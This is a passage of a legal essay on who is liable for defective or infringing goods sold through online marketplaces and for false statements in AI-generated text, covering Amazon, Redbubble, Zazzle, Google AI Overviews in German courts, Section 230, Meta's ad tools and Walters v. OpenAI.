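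Sharing the cost also affects prices. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one battery in 100,000 causes an injury worth $1 million. The expected cost is then $10 a battery, about twice what Amazon earned from the sale of Bolger's. If Amazon has to pay, it will want to charge the seller more, stop listing the batteries or insist on safer ones. Amazon objected in a later case that liability would raise prices for consumers and small businesses, and it probably would. But someone bears that cost under either rule, and without liability it falls entirely on the few people who get burned.

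That later case was *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021), in which another division of the same court went further because Amazon had never held the goods. Kisha Loomis ordered a $370 hoverboard for her son from a seller called TurnUpUp on 28 November 2015. On 10 December, while it was on its way, Amazon removed all outside sellers' hoverboard listings and emailed earlier buyers, having found 17 reports of hoverboards catching fire or smoking. Loomis did not remember getting the email. On 11 December she asked through Amazon's site whether the hoverboard would arrive before Christmas. It came on 16 December and caught fire on New Year's Eve while charging in her bedroom. She burned her hand and foot fighting the fire.

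Amazon called itself an online mall, but the court pointed out that a mall's owner doesn't usually stand between shops and customers in every transaction. The court thought Amazon had acted like a retailer or distributor by dealing with the customer, taking the order, passing it on, collecting the money and keeping a percentage. It also said that even a company outside the chain of sale can be liable if it profited directly from the product, was necessary to getting it to consumers, and had a substantial ability to influence how it was made or distributed. Amazon could exert that influence by requiring certification from Underwriters Laboratories, which sets safety standards and devises product tests, before listing a product.

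Both California rulings reversed decisions that had ended the cases early. They did not establish that the battery or the hoverboard was defective, or award damages.

The law professor Eric Goldman objected that every online marketplace, including eBay, does the five things on the court's list, and he is right about the list's reach (Eric Goldman's blog post *California Court Holds Amazon Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items Amazon Didn’t Fulfill*). Someone reselling an old lamp on eBay would probably still avoid strict liability, since California doesn't generally apply it to used goods, but it is less clear what would protect eBay itself when the goods are new. A better criterion might be whether the marketplace has the power to insist on safety tests. Justice Wiley emphasised that power in his separate opinion in *Loomis*, and the law firm Horvitz & Levy summarises his aim as minimising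 the social cost of accidents.

The judges disagreed about whether strict liability depends on owning the goods or on being able to influence their safety, and about whether courts or legislatures should extend it to online marketplaces. Warehousing doesn't explain the split, since Amazon won the cases over the headlamp and the remote control, which it had stored and shipped, but lost the case over the hoverboard, which it never handled.

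The title test is more predictable, so an online business can plan around it. But companies choose by contract who holds title, so Amazon could sell Cao a lamp, keep part of the price and avoid responsibility through a clause he had no reason to read. The Texas majority more or less acknowledged this when it said Amazon had built a business model "that is not title dependent". California's approach is less predictable but seems better suited to unreviewed goods, because it puts the loss on a company that could have asked for a test report.

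What the marketplace knew made little difference to any of these strict liability claims. Amazon had suspended Lenoge over several safety reports about its laptop batteries, and then blocked it permanently, less than two months before Bolger's battery exploded. She got a warning email only after she had sued, but her lawsuit was the first report Amazon had received about her model. In a negligence case the two sides could have argued about whether Amazon knew enough, but under strict liability Bolger only had to show that the battery was defective and had burned her.

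Sending a warning can create a legal duty. In another hoverboard case, described by Steptoe, the court rejected strict liability but held that Amazon had taken on a duty to warn by emailing customers about safety problems. The email did not mention the risk of fire or explosion, or that Amazon had stopped selling hoverboards worldwide. The ruling makes sense on those facts, but it could also lead a cautious company to send no email at all, at least in a state where it is not otherwise liable.

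### The safety regulator's answer

In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls, found unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of certain goods it had stored and shipped for outside sellers, and so was responsible for recalling them. The Commission did not need to decide whether Amazon was a seller. The goods included faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers without the required protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that failed flammability standards. In January 2025 the Commission issued an order setting out what Amazon had to do.

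Amazon challenged the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in federal court in Maryland and lost on 24 November 2026. The CPSC announced the next day that the judge had granted it summary judgment and dismissed the challenge, which concerned more than 400,000 products. Amazon said it had already carried out many of the remedies and was reviewing its options (Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026)), so an appeal is possible.

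This does not overturn the headlamp decision, although both cases came from Maryland and involved goods in Amazon's warehouses. The headlamp case concerned the state's law on compensation, while this one concerned a federal safety statute that uses a different word. A recall can remove a dangerous hair dryer from someone's home, but it doesn't compensate a person whom the dryer has already injured. The order also concerns goods that Amazon stored and shipped, so it wouldn't help someone in Kisha Loomis's position, whose purchase Amazon did not store and ship.

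The agency's route has a clear advantage for AI-designed goods because the agency can test the product itself. If software designs a child's nightdress that fails the flammability standard, the agency doesn't need to know who or what designed it, whether anyone reviewed the design, or what Amazon knew.

### Who makes a shirt that nobody has ordered yet?

Amazon made none of the goods in these cases. Print-on-demand companies are closer to Solid Gold Bomb because they make the goods or arrange for someone else to make them. Like Fowler, they work to order, but their users supply the pictures.

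On the marketplace Redbubble, outside printers make the goods, which reach the customer in Redbubble packaging, but Redbubble never owns them. Ohio State University sued Redbubble after finding shirts that used the university's trademarks. The trial judge thought Redbubble resembled Amazon and ruled in Redbubble's favor. In *Ohio State University v. Redbubble* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that Redbubble's users were not offering existing shirts, because the shirts would not have existed without Redbubble. The company might therefore be using the trademarks itself, so the court sent the case back for a closer look at Redbubble's part in making and delivering the goods.

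Whether a marketplace is liable for goods it never looked at can depend on whether its infringement is direct or contributory. A direct infringer uses someone's trademark, or copies someone's work, without permission, and can be liable without knowing it did anything wrong. A contributory infringer helps someone else infringe, and is normally liable only if it knew about the infringement.

In *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle*, an art publisher sued a marketplace that printed the goods it sold. Users had uploaded paintings whose copyrights the publisher controlled, and Zazzle sold goods with those paintings on them. American copyright law protects online services that meet certain conditions from damages over what their users upload. In 2017 a federal judge in California held that this protection did not cover the physical goods, because Zazzle made them and could control what it made. Zazzle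 pointed out that its process was automated, but the judge was not persuaded that automation deprived a manufacturer of control over its products. A jury awarded $460,800, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later restored the jury's finding that the infringement was wilful.

Printing also gives a company a chance to stop a sale. Zazzle had to print each design on an object and post it to a customer, whereas a website that only displays a picture may never have a reason to look at it again. In practice, the person at the printer may see hundreds of designs a day and be checking them for smudges. Still, a company that prints designs without checking them has chosen to make its own goods that way. Fowler's company would have had an even weaker defence than Zazzle's, because its own script also produced the designs.

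Redbubble is harder to classify because it doesn't hold title to the goods and hires others to print them. It would presumably not be liable for a defective shirt under the Texas test, but the Sixth Circuit thought it might be directly liable for trademark infringement on the same shirts.

### Knowing about one particular item

A marketplace that does not infringe directly may still be liable for contributory infringement. The clothing company Brandy Melville (legally Y.Y.G.M.) found copies of its designs on Redbubble and reported them. Redbubble removed them, but more appeared. A jury found Redbubble liable for contributory infringement and counterfeiting.

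In *Y.Y.G.M. v. Redbubble* (2023), the Ninth Circuit set aside the trial court's ruling on contributory liability and sent the issue back because the judge had applied too loose a standard. A marketplace is contributorily liable only if it knows of specific infringers or instances of infringement, or is wilfully blind to them. Knowing generally that its site has a counterfeiting problem is not enough, even if the problem involves the plaintiff's own trademarks.

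Wilful blindness means suspecting that something is wrong and deliberately avoiding confirmation. If a manager receives a message headed "fake Brandy Melville shirts, links below" and tells the staff not to open it, a court can treat the company as if it had read the message. If the manager only knows that some of several million designs are probably fakes, the company has no duty under this rule to look for them. Once it knows about a particular shirt, it has to make a genuine effort to deal with it.

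Trademark law has decent reasons not to make a marketplace act on every suspicion. Brandy Melville knows which shops it has licensed, but Redbubble can't tell from a heart printed on a shirt whether the seller has a license. If it had to act on every suspicion, it would probably delete many lawful designs and hurt the artists who made them.

The rule works badly when software produces the designs. Suppose a seller lists 10,000 shirts designed with an image model, and a trademark owner reports 50 of them. The marketplace removes the 50, and the seller's software lists 50 slightly different ones overnight. The marketplace has no specific knowledge of the new listings, but it does know about the seller, and repeated complaints about the same account ought to count under the Ninth Circuit's wording. Otherwise a business could avoid liability by generating designs faster than anyone can report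 them.

### How far the shirt cases reach

The Redbubble and Zazzle cases were about trademarks and copyright, so they do not settle who pays when a product injures someone. If the ink on a shirt burned a customer's skin, the claim would be an ordinary one about a defective product. The company that printed the shirt would be the manufacturer, and what it knew about the design would hardly matter.

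*Zazzle* applies less well to reputational harm. If a shirt falsely accused a real person of a crime, the printer would find it hard to argue under *Zazzle* that the shirt was somebody else's product. But defamation, unlike direct copyright infringement, usually requires some degree of fault, so proof that the company printed the accusation would not be enough.

The specific-knowledge rule also seems a poor model for physical safety. A trademark owner can search a marketplace for its own logo, but someone buying a hoverboard can't search for the one that will catch fire, and may not know that hoverboards do. Under negligence law, a company that knows a type of product is dangerous may have to take reasonable precautions before anyone complains about a particular item, as Amazon did when it removed all the hoverboard listings.

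### AI-written guides and AI-designed goods

In August 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Amazon was selling mushroom foraging guides that appeared to be AI-generated, and that the New York Mycological Society had warned people about them. The Guardian (2023) ran samples from four guides through a detection tool, which rated all of them as AI-written. Such tools make mistakes, but the text was worrying regardless of who wrote it. An experienced forager told the newspaper that the samples treated smell and taste as ways to identify a mushroom, which could encourage readers to taste a poisonous one. Amazon removed some of the books.

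A reader who was poisoned after following one of these guides might find it easier than Loomis did to show that Amazon was the seller. Many self-published paperbacks come from Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing. The author uploads a file, Amazon prints each copy when someone orders it, and the author receives a royalty. The product page usually names Amazon as the seller. Amazon would then be making and selling the book much as Zazzle made and sold its mugs. That would probably satisfy California's test. It might also satisfy the ownership test used in Maryland and Texas, depending on the contract, and Ohio's requirement of control over the product. If an outside seller had printed the book and posted it to the customer, Amazon would be in the same position as in the caffeine and hoverboard cases.

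The poisoned reader could win the argument that defeated McMillan and still lose the case. The book's paper and glue were not defective, and American courts have generally not treated the ideas in a book as a product.

The reader's remaining claim is negligence. Amazon would say that it had no reason to know this particular book was wrong, and might cite the Redbubble ruling. The reader could answer that Amazon had known since 2023 that dangerous guides of this type were on sale. Since September 2023 Amazon has also required people who use its publishing service to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, although it does not tell shoppers. It therefore has a list of such books, though an incomplete one, because careless or dishonest publishers may not declare anything. Amazon could search the list for words such as "mushroom", "foraging" and "dosage" and send those books to an expert.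 That is much less work than reading every book, and it would be hard to call it unreasonable. It is much less certain that a court would say Amazon had a legal duty to do it.

AI-designed goods raise fewer new questions. If a seller asks a model to design a phone charger, has a factory make it and lists it on Amazon, the charger is in the same position as Loomis's hoverboard. In California Amazon may be liable for a defect, and in Texas it won't be unless it held title. A service that makes objects from customers' files, such as a 3D printing company, looks more like Zazzle. If it printed a child's toy, it would have trouble claiming to be only a marketplace, although it might still argue that it only provided a manufacturing service to whoever supplied the design.

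Trademark rules may give victims of reputational harm very little recourse. In August 2023, Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and believed to be AI-generated. When she complained, Amazon asked whether she had a trademark registration for her name. She did not, and Amazon initially declined to remove the books, taking them down only after her account spread online. Amazon had specific knowledge of which books she meant, but its complaints process had been designed for trademark owners.

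## Is generated text the company's own statement or someone else's?

Amazon didn't write the books that appeared under Jane Friedman's name, and outside sellers wrote the product pages for the battery and the hoverboard. Legislatures have often protected online services that carry other people's material. In the European Union, a company that hosts such material is generally not liable for it until it knows the material is unlawful and fails to act. This rule, called notice-based liability, is now in the Digital Services Act of 2022. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 can protect a service even after someone has complained. Neither law protects a company from liability for its own statements.

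Generated text is hard to classify as either the company's own statement or someone else's. Suppose Google's software uses six web pages to generate a paragraph about a bookshop. The information may come from the pages, but neither their owners nor anyone at Google wrote the paragraph. If a court treats the paragraph as Google's statement, the bookshop can sue Google much as it could sue a newspaper. If the court treats it as a rearrangement of the pages' contents, Google may have a defence, and the bookshop may have nobody to sue except website owners who never mentioned the shop.

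### From search suggestions to search results

German courts first faced this problem with much simpler software. In May 2010 R.S., the founder of a company selling food supplements and cosmetics, found that when someone typed his name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had no connection with either, and that none of the search results suggested one. The suggestions were based partly on counts of what other people had searched for.

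In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) treated search suggestions that linked a man's name with fraud as Google's own content, because Google's program, not a third party, had joined the words. The rule protecting hosts of other people's material therefore did not apply. The court also found that the combination implied a real connection between the man and fraud, since people use the suggestions expecting them to relate to the name. The lower courts in Cologne had thought the suggestions meant only that other people had typed those words, which was true.

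The BGH nevertheless limited Google's liability. Developing and running autocomplete was a lawful business, and a harmful combination arose only because of what users had typed. The court thought Google could be blamed at most for failing to take precautions. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance. It normally became responsible only once it knew of a violation, and from then on it had to prevent similar ones. The court sent the case back to Cologne on that basis.

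The 2013 ruling shows that a court can treat a statement as a company's own and still hold the company liable only after notice, which is much the same protection a host gets. Deciding who authored AI output may therefore not settle who is liable for it, though people who argue about the subject often treat authorship as the whole issue.

In 2018 the BGH ruled that a search engine does not have to examine websites before linking to them in ordinary search results and can wait for "concrete evidence" of a violation, the broadcaster DW reported. The court reasoned that nobody could find their way through the internet without search engines, and that Google usually has no contact with the people behind a web page, so it can't easily find out whether an accusation there is true. It required Google to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that was obvious at first glance.

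### A bookshop and somebody else's scam

On 20 January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview beginning with "Yes" appeared above the search results. AI Overviews are summaries that a generative model writes afresh in response to a search.

Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) reproduces the overview, which described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The shop supposedly lured customers into subscription traps, kept demanding money from people who had paid, and changed its name to make itself harder to identify. The text linked it to two other companies and misspelled the name of one of its imprints. It advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely cautious. A second search six days later produced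 a different text with a new accusation about surprise invoices after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned another business and did not mention the publisher. The software had apparently treated separate businesses as one. Germany's association of publishers and booksellers supplied an affidavit that the publisher had no connection with them.

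The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a text that was similar in its main points, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overview changed, and new versions included advice not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. This was a good correction, but it is hard to tell from the judgment whether anyone at Google caused it. Google attributed it to a revision through machine learning.

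On 28 May the Munich court ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations. It classed Google as a direct infringer, whose own conduct causes the harm, rather than an indirect one, who only contributes to someone else's conduct. According to the official German text (LG München I, 2026), such an order does not depend on fault.

The court gave some weight to the form of the overview, which answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. It gave more weight to the claims that the publisher was connected with the other companies and switched among those names, neither of which appeared in any linked page. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

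### Why the older protection did not carry over

Google relied on the 2013 and 2018 rulings. Munich Regional Court I replied that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the overview had composed an answer. It also thought the practical reasons for protecting search engines were much weaker here, because people could search the internet before AI Overviews existed and the ordinary list of links still appears below them. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it did not explain why.

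The judges also found that Google could check an overview without investigating the outside world, because it has both the text and the pages the overview supposedly summarises and can compare them, automatically if necessary. Even a crude check might have worked in this case, because the fraud accusation cited a page about a different company. A program could have searched the law firm's article for the publisher's name and, not finding it, withheld any accusation that depended on that article. Subtler errors would be harder to catch, and the checking software would make mistakes of its own.

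Google's lawyers argued that users could verify the overview by following its links, and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated information. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker doesn't normally escape liability just because a reader could have discovered the error elsewhere. German courts already apply that principle to magazine covers, because many people read a headline without opening the magazine. The overview made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links. That is hard for Google to dispute, because the summary is mainly meant to save people from opening them.

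The publisher also had nobody else to sue. It could not get an order against the websites because they had not made the false connection. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, it could leave up any false accusation that took some investigation to disprove. The court thought this would leave an unacceptable gap in protection.

This reasoning is most convincing for the invented links between companies. But the order also covers claims that the shop failed to unlock digital content and ignored customers' letters, and Google had presented online reviews with roughly similar complaints. The court still ruled for the publisher. German law required Google to prove damaging factual claims, and anonymous reviews did not prove them. Google had also put the claims in its own words, so it could not say that it was only displaying what others had written.

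At least part of the order would therefore still have applied to Google even if it had checked the overview perfectly against the sources. Such a check can show that a reviewer complained about a shop, but not that the complaint was justified. An overview would probably be safer if it said that three reviewers reported trouble unlocking their magazines, instead of stating as fact that the shop doesn't unlock them. The judges did not rule on wording that attributes the complaint to reviewers.

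The court refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collection agency, because the claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publisher had not shown it to be false. It also refused to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions in a disreputable way, saying that neither overview contained that claim. The judges seem to have missed a line, since the screenshot in the official text shows the first overview ending with almost exactly those words.

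### What the Munich order leaves open

The order is a preliminary injunction, which courts grant quickly and on limited evidence to stop a continuing harm. It awards no damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach and must pay 80% of the court costs. The false texts had already disappeared, but the court thought the same algorithms could produce them again, and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

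The court also did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains. It wrote that a duty beginning only when someone points out a possible violation might be worth considering, but it did not need to choose, because the publisher had undisputedly complained and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. Elsewhere in the judgment, however, the court denies Google the notice-based protection that search engines enjoy, so the two passages are in tension.

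The difference is fairly small for an injunction, because the company always knows about the statement by the time a judge rules. It would matter much more if the publisher claimed compensation for customers it lost between 20 January and 2 February, before it complained.

Google said on 12 June that it would challenge the ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", but The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that Google did not explain how such errors differ from the normal working of AI Overviews. At the end of August, the ruling's entry in Bavaria's official case-law database listed no appeal court, though the entry may just have been out of date. Until a higher court rules, the judgment is one regional court's view and does not bind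 the others.

### Imitation perfume in Berlin

Four days later, another regional court took a different view in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company objected that Google's AI Overviews and conversational AI Mode mentioned its brands when people asked for "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones. The answers listed suppliers and linked to their sites. The court refused to ban the answers.

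The company's main claim was for trademark infringement, which required it to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The EU's highest court had held in 2022 that a marketplace can meet this requirement if ordinary shoppers might think it is the seller, for instance because it shows its own logo beside every listing and ships the goods. LG Berlin II thought that nobody would suppose Google was selling imitation perfume, and that users would see the overview as a new format for search results. The advertisements that sometimes appeared above the overview did not change this, because the EU court had held in 2010 that a search engine does not itself use a brand name merely by selling advertisements that appear when people search for that name. The perfume company had also not pointed to any sign that the text favoured Google's advertisers' sites.

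*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the Berlin and Munich decisions and concludes that they do not necessarily conflict. The texts in the Berlin case largely kept to what the ordinary search results contained, while the overview in the Munich case added accusations and advice. On that reading, a company becomes responsible as its software's output departs from the sources.

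That explains the results, but the two courts also described the same technology in incompatible ways. The Munich judges attributed the overview to Google because only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin judges found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the patterns the AI had recognised. They also thought users don't expect Google to create content of its own. The Berlin court's description seems hard to apply to an accusation that no third party had published.

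The perfume company also told the court expressly that it was not making the simpler argument that Google had failed to act after notice, so the Berlin judges had no reason to consider whether Google should have removed anything.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, groups the Munich judgment with a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and the Hamm ruling against Aesthetify. He concludes that any company placing a generative system before the public "now owns what that system says". That is too strong, given the Berlin decision. He also expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in the Hamm case. A ruling against Aesthetify would not necessarily settle Google's position, because Aesthetify's chatbot was answering questions about the company's own doctors, while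 Google was summarising other people's websites.

The user could in theory also be the speaker. In a copyright case published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's database of court decisions, a court held that a language model's operators were responsible for its output in response to simple prompts. Responsibility might pass to a user who deliberately provoked the output. Copyright has its own rules on who commits an infringement, but the distinction seems sensible for false statements too, since a user who asks whether a shop is a scam has not supplied the answer.

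### Two early online services and Section 230

American law on this question goes back to two New York cases about dial-up online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter called Rumorville had allegedly described a rival as a start-up scam. CompuServe carried the newsletter in one of its forums, but an outside firm wrote it and uploaded each issue before CompuServe had a chance to read it. A federal judge ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a newsstand or library, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamation.

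Its competitor Prodigy tried to keep its message boards suitable for families. It published content guidelines, screened messages for offensive words with software, and had volunteers who could delete posts. Users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far too many for its staff to read. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that by exercising this control Prodigy had made itself a publisher, with a publisher's liability. (The user had a point about the firm. Two of its leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and Martin Scorsese made *The Wolf of Wall Street* about it.)

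Together, the rulings gave online services a reason not to screen anything, and Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 largely to remove it. The law's main provision bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Another protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Section 230 gives stronger protection than German law does. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to ring Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He complained, but more advertisements appeared, and at one point he got an abusive call about every two minutes. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his claim against America Online even though the company knew about the posts. Under the German rulings, his first complaint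 would probably have obliged the company to prevent the later advertisements.

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so an American version of the perfume case would depend on trademark law alone. It also did not protect Amazon from Angela Bolger's claim, because she sued over a battery and not over the words on its product page.

For generated text, the important limit is the definition of an "information content provider", which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A service can therefore lose its protection even if a user supplied most of the material. Courts ask whether the service made a material contribution, meaning that it helped create what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision about Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and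 whether they had children, and allegedly used the answers to discriminate in housing. The site was protected for what users chose to write in an open comments box, but not for the required questions.

The same court said that a website stays protected if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but if it deletes "not" from a message that someone did not steal a painting, it has created the libel and is responsible for it. Inserting a bookshop's name into a warning about another company looks much more like deleting "not" than correcting the spelling.

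### Meta's advertising tools

On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in northern California, decided two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms. Both concerned pump-and-dump schemes, in which criminals persuade people to buy a cheap share, which drives up its price, and then sell their own holdings before the price collapses. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* quotes the rulings at length.

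The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images to promote an advertiser's message. If a user asks for an advertisement promising enormous weekly returns, the tool produces several versions containing language the user didn't write. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' instructions, but he thought the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

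In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the scammers' advertisements used the plaintiffs' likenesses and falsely claimed that the plaintiffs endorsed certain investments. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms showed the advertisements to more people. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had decided what to say, and Meta had given them neutral tools for spreading it.

The rulings distinguish writing an advertisement from distributing it. This distinction is workable but doesn't match the harm very closely, because a clumsy advertisement seen by a million people may do more damage than a polished one seen by ten. Another appeals court might have treated *Suddeth* differently. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case over the death of a ten-year-old girl, the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of dangerous videos to her was the company's own expression and fell outside Section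 230.

*Bouck* also raises the question of whether the scammer or Meta's tool supplied the false claims. If the scammer typed in a promise of 30% a week and the tool only made it livelier, Meta would have contributed to the advertisement but perhaps not to what made it unlawful. If the tool added an invented testimonial, Meta would clearly have contributed to the illegality. Comparing the scammers' instructions with the tool's output could have shown which happened. At this stage, though, Seeborg had to accept as true the plaintiffs' allegation that Meta had generated some of the false statements.

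The plaintiffs also accused Meta of aiding the fraud, which raised the question of what Meta knew. Seeborg wrote that even a cursory look at one advertisement would have aroused suspicion. Meta argued that software, not a person, had reviewed it. Seeborg called this "confounding" and wrote that Meta had chosen to screen advertisements with software and "does not now get to claim it had no idea".

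Goldman finds this superficial. He thinks the judge either assumed that a company knows whatever its software has processed or treated automated screening as wilful blindness, without properly arguing for either. He points out that machines now scan a great deal without human involvement, so courts should consider carefully whether to condemn the practice.

The criticism seems mostly right. A company that screens millions of advertisements with software is not avoiding a particular one, unlike a manager who refuses to open an email. *Stratton Oakmont* also shows the risk of a court treating an attempt at screening as a reason for liability. But Meta's answer can't be a complete defence, or a company could avoid knowing anything by removing its staff. A more useful question is what Meta's employees knew about the filter. If their tests showed that it regularly passed advertisements like this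 one, the company knew about a problem it could have fixed, even if nobody had seen the advertisement.

No one got to examine that evidence, because in June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which stops many investors from bringing what is really a securities fraud claim under state law. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the false advertisements. Meta replied that the case was therefore about its own false statements in connection with buying shares, and the judge agreed. The 1998 law barred the suit if the statements had mattered to the purchases, and the claims failed anyway if they had not. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

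The March ruling on Section 230 is therefore a trial judge's reasoning in a case the plaintiffs lost. Other judges can adopt it but don't have to. The case failed for a reason specific to securities, which would not stop a bookshop from suing over a false accusation of fraud.

### The argument for protecting generated text

A developer could still reasonably argue that Section 230 covers its model's output. The statute protects a service from liability for information that someone else provided, and it does not require the service to repeat that information word for word. When an overview summarises web pages, the information comes from their authors, and the software applies the same method to every subject. The developer can no more read each answer in advance than CompuServe could read Rumorville. If it were liable for every error, it might withdraw a useful service, the sort of result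 Congress wanted to avoid.

Older appeals court rulings give this argument some support. Colin O'Kroley searched for himself on Google and found a snippet with the words "indecency with a child" shortly before his name. A legal digest had listed his unrelated case next to one about that crime, and Google's software had cut the text so that the two ran together. He sued, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because this automated trimming was ordinary editing of somebody else's text. The court also held that Google didn't lose that protection by leaving the result up after he complained.

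In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), fraudulent locksmiths had published false addresses, and Google's software had turned those addresses into pins on its maps. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., treated each pin as the locksmiths' information in another form. A developer would argue that a model likewise turns existing information into sentences.

The comparison works for an accurate summary of a false page. If a blogger writes that a shop cheats its customers and the overview reports that the blogger says so, the falsehood comes from the blogger, whom the shop can sue. The comparison works badly for a hallucination, because no website supplied the false claim. The locksmiths had given Google the false addresses it mapped, but no website had connected the Munich publisher with the other companies. *O'Kroley* is closer, since the software in that case also created a false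 impression by joining unrelated things. But Google had only shortened a text there, and readers could recognise the result as a fragment, whereas the overview about the publisher contained a new sentence beginning with "Yes".

Training a model on text that other people wrote does not make those people the source of its output, though a developer might argue that it does. The same argument would apply to journalists, who also learned to write by reading other people, and nobody thinks the authors they read provided the information in their articles.

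Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics went beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, and that Section 230 would not protect them. The court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark has no legal force.

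The wording "in whole or in part" makes the sceptics' view more persuasive, at least for false claims that first appear in the output. American courts would then probably protect faithful summaries but not invented claims, which is close to the line SKW Schwarz drew between Munich and Berlin. They might be more lenient towards Google than the Munich court was about the customer reviews, because other people made the complaints in those reviews.

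Losing Section 230 protection would not by itself make Google liable for an overview. An American plaintiff suing for defamation would still have to prove some degree of fault. The Munich publisher did not have to prove fault because it sought a court order rather than money.

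## Can a company be at fault for a falsehood that none of its staff saw?

In American defamation law, fault depends largely on what the speaker knew or should have known. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official can win a defamation case only by proving actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to other public figures and explained that a speaker is reckless if they published the statement despite serious doubts about its truth. Private people usually have to prove only negligence.

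These questions make sense for a newspaper, because a reporter wrote the story and an editor probably read it. When a chatbot invents a crime, nobody at the company knows the sentence exists. A literal reading of the actual malice rule would then protect the company, however bad its software was. Negligence looks more promising for victims, since careless people often don't know what harm they are causing.

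### The radio host and the embezzlement claim

On 3 May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist for the gun website AmmoLand, was looking into a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He was on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. He pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. Then he gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a summary, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links.

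Riehl kept trying and eventually got a summary in which the suit accused the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzling from it. ChatGPT identified this person as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who does not appear in the real complaint. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the summary was false, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

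Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment for three reasons. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had not suffered any harm. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes these reasons as independent of one another.

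Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the *Bouck* ruling, calls the lawsuit terrible and thinks it offers only limited lessons (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). He is right that almost any defendant would have won it, but other courts that adopt Cason's reasoning about warnings and negligence could reject much stronger claims.

### One reader at a time

A defamatory statement has to reach at least one person other than its subject, which lawyers call publication, and this one reached Riehl. OpenAI argued early on that there had been no publication, because ChatGPT was a tool that he had misused despite repeated warnings. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reported that Cason let the case go ahead in January 2024 without much explanation. OpenAI eventually won on other grounds.

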